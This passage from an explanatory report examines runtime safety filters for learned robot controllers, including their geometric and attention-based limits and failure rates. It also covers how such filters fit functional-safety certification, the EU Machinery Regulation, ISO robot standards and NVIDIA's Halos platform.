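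Both kinds of varied demonstration also beat ordinary ones by at least 20 percentage points when obstacles had new sizes, types or positions. Varied demonstrations of one task also helped with another. A model trained on 100 varied demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones of the drawer task closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% for a model trained only on ordinary demonstrations.

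Varied training did not remove the need for the filter. In the sponge task without the filter, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in only 80% of runs after training on varied paths and 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

Huang and colleagues also give a short proof of why the method can help. Let $p_0$ describe how often the robot is in each state in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the same for varied ones, and $p_{\mathbb S}$ for a robot running with the filter. If a share $\beta$ of the training data is varied, then the distance between the training data and the filtered robot is at most

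$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S})+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb S})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two distributions differ. With $\beta=0.75$, as in the experiments, and invented distances of 0.8 for ordinary and 0.4 for varied demonstrations, the result is at most 0.5. The proof assumes that the varied demonstrations really are closer to what the filtered robot will encounter. Engineers cannot check this in advance, and retraining the model also changes which states the filtered robot visits. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof.

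### What the geometric proof leaves out

According to Agarwal, the mathematical proof behind these systems' barrier functions has four requirements. The hazard must stay still, its exact shape and position must be known, the robot must start in a safe state, and the filter must always be able to find a permitted action. The physical system meets none of these conditions fully, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as a measured result and not a guarantee. If Agarwal's filter finds no permitted action, it lets the model's original action through, whereas KNOWS stops the arm. Park and colleagues likewise call their margin practical rather than formal, and they do not calculate how far the arm's low-level controller may depart from the filtered command.

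A geometric filter can tolerate small errors in position. Agarwal's estimate of the hazard's centre was typically off by about 21 mm, and shifting the ellipsoid by a further 25 mm preserved 92% of the benefit. Bolla's filter, which simulates contacts exactly, was much more sensitive. An error of about 3 mm removed 70% of its gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Keeping well clear of an object requires less precision than predicting whether a push will move it 5 mm.

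Identifying the wrong object is worse, because the proof then applies to a different object. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model in Agarwal's system gave the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. The average collision rate did not reveal this. Tabbara and colleagues state that the sentence-based filter has no formal guarantee. The *RoboSafe* guard let through 5% of hazardous instructions on one benchmark, which puts no limit on its error rate in a different home. Conformal calibration could provide such a limit only if new instructions resembled the calibration cases, and they would not if someone were deliberately looking for instructions that get through.

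Another problem is that the filter relies on the controller's attention, so the two may make errors at the same time. Park and colleagues recorded 80 episodes of long tasks, 44 successful and 36 failed. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had more attention on the correct target early in the episode 89% of the time. They present this as a useful warning signal, and it could be one, but it also means that the filter's information about the target tends to be worse when the controller is about to fail. If $\pi_{0.5}$ mistakes the wine bottle for its target and concentrates on it, KNOWS will remove the bottle from its list of obstacles. KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle when attention is spread out, but this rule doesn't help when attention is concentrated on the wrong object.

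Fine-tuning the model on varied demonstrations, as InteR-VLA does, could change which attention head follows the target, so engineers would have to search for it again. Updates cause a similar problem for filters that read a planner's latent.

The attention signal takes little compute, but a separate judgement need not take much either. The set of objects a robot may touch rarely changes during a task, even if the objects move constantly. Once per episode, Agarwal's system takes about 1.1 s on a laptop to name the hazard and 0.5 s to locate it. Each tracking update then takes 3 ms. A separate model could read the instruction once and list the objects that the robot may touch, such as the bowl and the plate. The controller's attention could then choose between those two at each moment, but could never exempt the wine bottle. None of these studies tested that combination, and it would still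 fail if the separate model misinterpreted the instruction or the bottle was hidden from the cameras.

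## Certification, standards and law

A company that relies on a runtime check has to convince people outside the company that it works. In Europe, these may include a notified body, an independent organisation that examines certain products before they go on sale. Most of the results above would not satisfy such a body. With Agarwal's filter, for example, the arm still hit stationary hazards in about a quarter of episodes. That is progress in research, but factory safety equipment is often required to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

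### What functional safety expects

*Functional safety* is the branch of engineering for equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a scanner that stops a robot when someone steps into its path. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 13849 applies similar ideas to machine control systems. Engineers list the faults each part can have, such as a broken wire or a relay that sticks, and estimate how often each one occurs. They add duplicate parts and self-tests until the whole function meets a required failure rate. For a function in continuous use, safety integrity level (SIL) 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and SIL 3 fewer than one in ten million. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards instead prescribe how carefully engineers must specify, write and test it. Engineers then validate the finished design once.

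A conventional predictive check fits this scheme fairly well. For the stopping-distance check in the warehouse aisle, an assessor can ask for the braking deceleration with the heaviest load, the longest delay between sensing and braking, and a test in which someone unplugs a sensor. If the computer running a predictive safety filter finishes its calculation too late, the robot carries out its stored backup manoeuvre, so this fault also ends in a safe state.

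A learned predictor fits badly into a safety analysis based on component faults, partly because it can be wrong when nothing has broken. In one of Negri's scenarios, warehouse staff wear yellow vests that did not appear in the training data. The network confidently misclassifies them and the robot does not stop. Every component works as designed, so a list of component faults would not include this failure.

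Achievable failure rates are also far higher than the required ones. Negri proposes that a warehouse robot's perception should detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, so a network that missed 1,000 of them would pass. If the same rate held in service and a person came within braking distance ten times an hour, the robot would miss someone about every five hours. To keep dangerous failures to one in a million hours, other safeguards would have to catch all but one in 200,000 of these misses. Margins from conformal calibration have the same problem, because small error rates add up over many predictions.

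Testing alone cannot practically show that dangerous failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once per million hours on average, one robot would have to run for three million hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation. A hundred robots would need almost three and a half years, and an update to the network during that time could make the earlier results irrelevant.

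Negri proposes continuing to validate the robot while it works. If a supervisor detected unfamiliar inputs, drift or a degraded sensor, it would slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds, and engineers would test this by injecting faults. A drop of more than 5% in a live performance measure would lead to an investigation within 24 hours. An assessor could verify both criteria. But a robot moving at 2 m/s could travel up to 4 m in those two seconds, so the supervisor can't replace a check on each action.

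### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 directive that governs the sale of machines in Europe today. It covers robots in factories and warehouses, but not aircraft, cars or military machines. Its annex of safety requirements has special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers must design these systems so that:

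- The machine does nothing beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function can record data about its safety-related decisions, and these data remain available for a year in case an authority asks for them.
- It is possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe. The text does not state who makes the correction, but the obvious candidate is a person with a stop button or a remote control.

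A geometric filter can enforce the limit on movement space, because it only has to compare predicted positions with a boundary. The limit on tasks is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, which accepts any sentence as an instruction. Its manufacturer would probably have to list the permitted tasks and add a filter that blocks the others.

The recording rule is also easier to meet with a simple check. A stopping-distance filter could save the speed, the clearance and its decision, and an inspector could redo the calculation by hand. The latent safety filter in the Skittles test used a list of about 98,000 numbers for each decision. Saving those numbers at four bytes each, for 15 decisions a second, would take roughly 21 GB an hour. An inspector could not tell from them why the filter had accepted an action. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the records must be.

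Neither the machine nor its operators may change the machine's settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Robots in the RoboSAPIENS project adapt their own behaviour, so the project would have to show that no adaptation can create a hazard. Its Legitimate step, which tests each plan before the robot adopts it, could supply part of the evidence.

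Supplier updates are easier to accommodate if the manufacturer plans for them. According to the preamble to the EU's Machinery Regulation, the risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when the machine goes on sale. An unforeseen change counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a hazard or increases a risk and makes significant new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change has to have the machine's conformity assessed again. A check that needs no model of the controller still works after the controller is updated, so the manufacturer can assess it once for a whole series of planned controllers.

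The Regulation also requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt autonomous machines to communicate what they are going to do and why. A filter that already holds a verified plan could display it. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet all of the Regulation's objectives, the machine must come as close to them as possible. An imperfect predictor could therefore be acceptable, but the manufacturer would have to justify why no better safeguard was available.

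### When the safety function itself learns

The Regulation treats a learned controller differently from a learned safety component. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories of product. One covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and another covers machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body has to examine only the learned safety system.

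According to the preamble, these systems are treated this way because their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity could make harm more likely and more severe. The provisions do not cover software that only executes programmed functions and cannot learn or evolve. A robot with a learned controller and a conventional safety filter would therefore probably not need compulsory third-party assessment on this ground, since the filter does not learn and the controller does not perform the safety function. A latent safety filter, or a learned person detector that feeds a conventional speed limiter, probably would need it.

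The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is uncertain whether the term covers a network that a supplier trains once and then freezes. Such a network cannot evolve in service, which favours exemption. However, the exemption is for software that is incapable of learning and executes only programmed functions, and nobody programmed the network's behaviour line by line. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on standards, describes considerable debate over the term and warns that it reaches much further than many engineers assume. Until authorities or courts settle the question, a cautious manufacturer would treat a frozen network that performs a safety function as covered.

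The European Union amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. A paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the Regulation's start date did not change. Without the amendment, a learned safety component in a machine would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

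This leaves about eighteen months in which learned safety components need third-party assessment but the new AI requirements may not yet apply. Manufacturers normally show conformity by following harmonised standards, which the EU recognises for that purpose. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that none yet covered AI under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until the standards exist, manufacturers should assess risks using current technical standards and consider the state of science to avoid liability. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can use a predictive check that no standard describes if the technical file shows how it meets the safety requirements.

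### Industrial arms and robots that balance

International standards are catching up at different speeds. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards.

The most mature standard is ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and has a 2025 edition. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on the legal risks of humanoid robots, its second part now includes the rules of ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work close to people. It also refers to "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots. The change makes sense given the Munich experiments, in which the same arm could safely touch a hand at a much higher speed with a blunt tool than with an edged one.

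ISO/TS 15066 already included a simple predictive check. A robot that avoids contact by keeping its distance must stay at least this far from a person:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops, $S_r$ is the robot's travel during its reaction time, and $S_s$ is its travel while braking. $C$ allows for a body part that enters the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and the two $Z$ terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The first three terms add up to the 1.16 m calculated earlier for the KUKA arm.

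The method assumes that a person moves at 1.6 m/s, as the Munich shield does, unless the system measures the person's speed. The method doesn't specify whether a robot may rely on a learned forecast of where someone will go. A predictive check can use the limits on contact energy and force directly as constraints. The exception is the draft's rule that any contact below 0.25 m/s is safe, which does not hold for heavy arms and sharp tools.

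BSI, the British standards body, notes in a proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. It adds that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the standard for personal care robots does not apply in industry. None of the three therefore fully covered a humanoid in a factory.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill that gap. It covers legged, wheeled and other robots that need active control to stay upright, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. In 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*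 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard would be ready in mid-2028. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow.

The backup manoeuvre is the hardest problem for predictive checks on a humanoid robot. Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop has to end with the power to the motors cut off, but a humanoid without power may fall on someone. The Regulation also allows a stop that keeps the motors powered, as long as the control system monitors and maintains the stop, and it requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks. A humanoid could therefore step into a stable stance and hold it, or kneel before switching off. Either manoeuvre depends on software that keeps the robot balanced, so an assessor has to examine that software as well as the filter that triggers the manoeuvre. If a neural network does the balancing, the safety function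 contains AI even if the filter does not.

China is also planning mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including standards for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The industry ministry opened a consultation on the plans in December 2026, 周 and 张 (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ethical rules would require each robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter, to help investigators trace it after an accident. These are proposals to write standards, so they do not yet determine how anyone would assess a predictive check.

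### AI in functional safety

A third set of documents deals with AI directly. In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469). It describes risks and available methods but, as a technical report, does not set requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them.

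The German standards body's project entry for the first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists the uses of AI that the specification covers. Examples from earlier sections fit each one:

| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A latent safety filter that predicts spills |
| A conventional safety function around an AI system | A predictive safety filter that supervises a learned controller |
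| AI as a tool for designing or verifying a safety function | The language-model tool that helped RoboSAPIENS engineers list uncertainties |

The specification would therefore allow AI inside the safety function as well as in the controller, and it is meant to set requirements for that use. Assessors of learned predictors currently lack such requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives worked examples. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. Negri expected publication during 2026, but in June NVIDIA still called the specification an emerging standard.

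### Halos for Robotics

Robot makers are already adopting safety technology without waiting for these documents. In June 2026 the chip company NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, hardware and software for building safety functions. Agility Robotics was the first company to adopt it, according to *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026). Its humanoid robot, Digit, works in factories and warehouses for customers that include Amazon, Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company.

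The design runs the safety functions on the same module as the rest of the computing but keeps them separate. According to NVIDIA, the module contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the main processors. The software can also divide the main computer into separate virtual machines, one for AI and one for safety-critical functions. If a neural network crashes or uses too much memory, the safety software should keep running.

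Halos monitors both the computer and the workspace. More than 22,000 built-in mechanisms check for hardware errors, including faults in memory, voltage, temperature and clock signals, and report them to the safety island and a separate safety microcontroller. Functional safety has always dealt with faults of this kind. To protect people nearby, NVIDIA offers a design called Outside-In Safety, in which fixed cameras watch the worksite, AI perception interprets the images, and safety logic changes what the robot does. Agility is building Halos into its proprietary human detection system for Digit, which is triggered mainly by the presence of a person. NVIDIA does not specify in its account of the platform how close a person must be before Digit slows or stops.

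NVIDIA says that the inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have assessed its work on cars and robots, and that the base software is certified to automotive safety standards. It describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable", meaning engineers could use it in a SIL 3 function if the rest of the function also qualified. This claim covers the computer rather than Digit. A processor can meet a strict limit on hardware failures but still run a network that fails to recognise a crouching worker. At launch, the platform was available only for early access, and NVIDIA stated that some of its robotics software was not yet for use in safety applications.

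NVIDIA runs an inspection lab that helps partners prepare for certification, but Dotson reports that TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions, TÜV SÜD and other bodies do the certifying. Agility's membership of the lab is therefore a step towards certification, but does not show that Agility has been certified. NVIDIA says it also leads the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and TS 22440. Its role gives the groups technical expertise, but also gives a company that sells computers for AI safety functions influence over the rules for those functions.

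### Should a safety function contain AI?

Some engineers would keep safety functions separate from any AI and make them deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same response within a known time. Baxter and colleagues took this position for the RoboSAPIENS project when they ruled out using neural networks to test a planned adaptation. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 takes a similar approach. The argument is that engineers can gather better evidence for a deterministic rule than for a neural network. They can test the rule against listed faults and usually find out why it fails, whereas retraining a network to correct one mistake may introduce another.

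NVIDIA takes the opposite position, arguing that "AI-driven safety is the key" because traditional methods assume a structured environment and cannot work once robots leave their cages. The company profits if customers agree, but its argument has merit. In Negri's design, for example, dedicated hardware with deterministic timing issues the stop command within 100 ms in at least 95% of cases. But the 100 ms begin when the robot detects a person, and detection depends on a neural network, so the hardware cannot stop the robot for someone the network misses.

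A laser scanner can detect obstacles without machine learning, but it cannot reliably tell a person from a pallet, so the robot has to treat both as people. Under Negri's rule of 0.5 m/s within a metre of a person, driving down a 10 m aisle lined with pallets would take 20 seconds, compared with less than seven at 1.5 m/s. A network that recognised pallets could let the robot drive at the higher speed, but if it mistook a worker for a pallet, the robot would pass the worker at three times the permitted speed, with nine times the kinetic energy.

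The dispute therefore depends on what the learned component is allowed to do. If a scanner sets the speed limit and a network can only lower it, the robot is no less safe when the network misses a person than it would be without the network, so an assessor needs little evidence about the network's accuracy. Sudden stops could still be hazardous for a robot that balances. If the network can raise the limit, its errors can injure people, and the evidence has to show that it meets the failure rate required of any other safety function. Much of the economic case for robots without cages depends on raising the limit.

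A contributor to *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested that an engineer might one day have to legally defend a decision not to use AI if it would have prevented an accident. The same contributor worried about people who train a network on some data and cheer when it behaves well, and wanted "solid proof of validity" along with proper control of requirements and software versions. These views are compatible because a learned detector could become an expected addition to a scanner well before anyone can justify replacing the scanner with it.

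Companies may not wait for that evidence. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months of October 2026, before ISO 25785-1 is due. Koetsier argues that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles rare situations, and cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, an AI training data supplier, who wants companies to show how they learn from each failure. iMerit has a commercial interest in that approach, and learning from failures after deployment means that some failures happen near people.

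Designers can reduce the evidence they need by limiting the harm that a mistake can cause, for example by keeping the robot slow enough that even an unexpected contact is gentle. Under the draft ISO limit of 1.6 J for blunt contact with the chest, an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg could move at about 0.87 m/s. A 50 kg humanoid walking into someone would have to stay below about 0.25 m/s. Light arms with imperfect learned perception could therefore work beside people, but a humanoid at a useful walking speed would still need a person detector that almost never fails.
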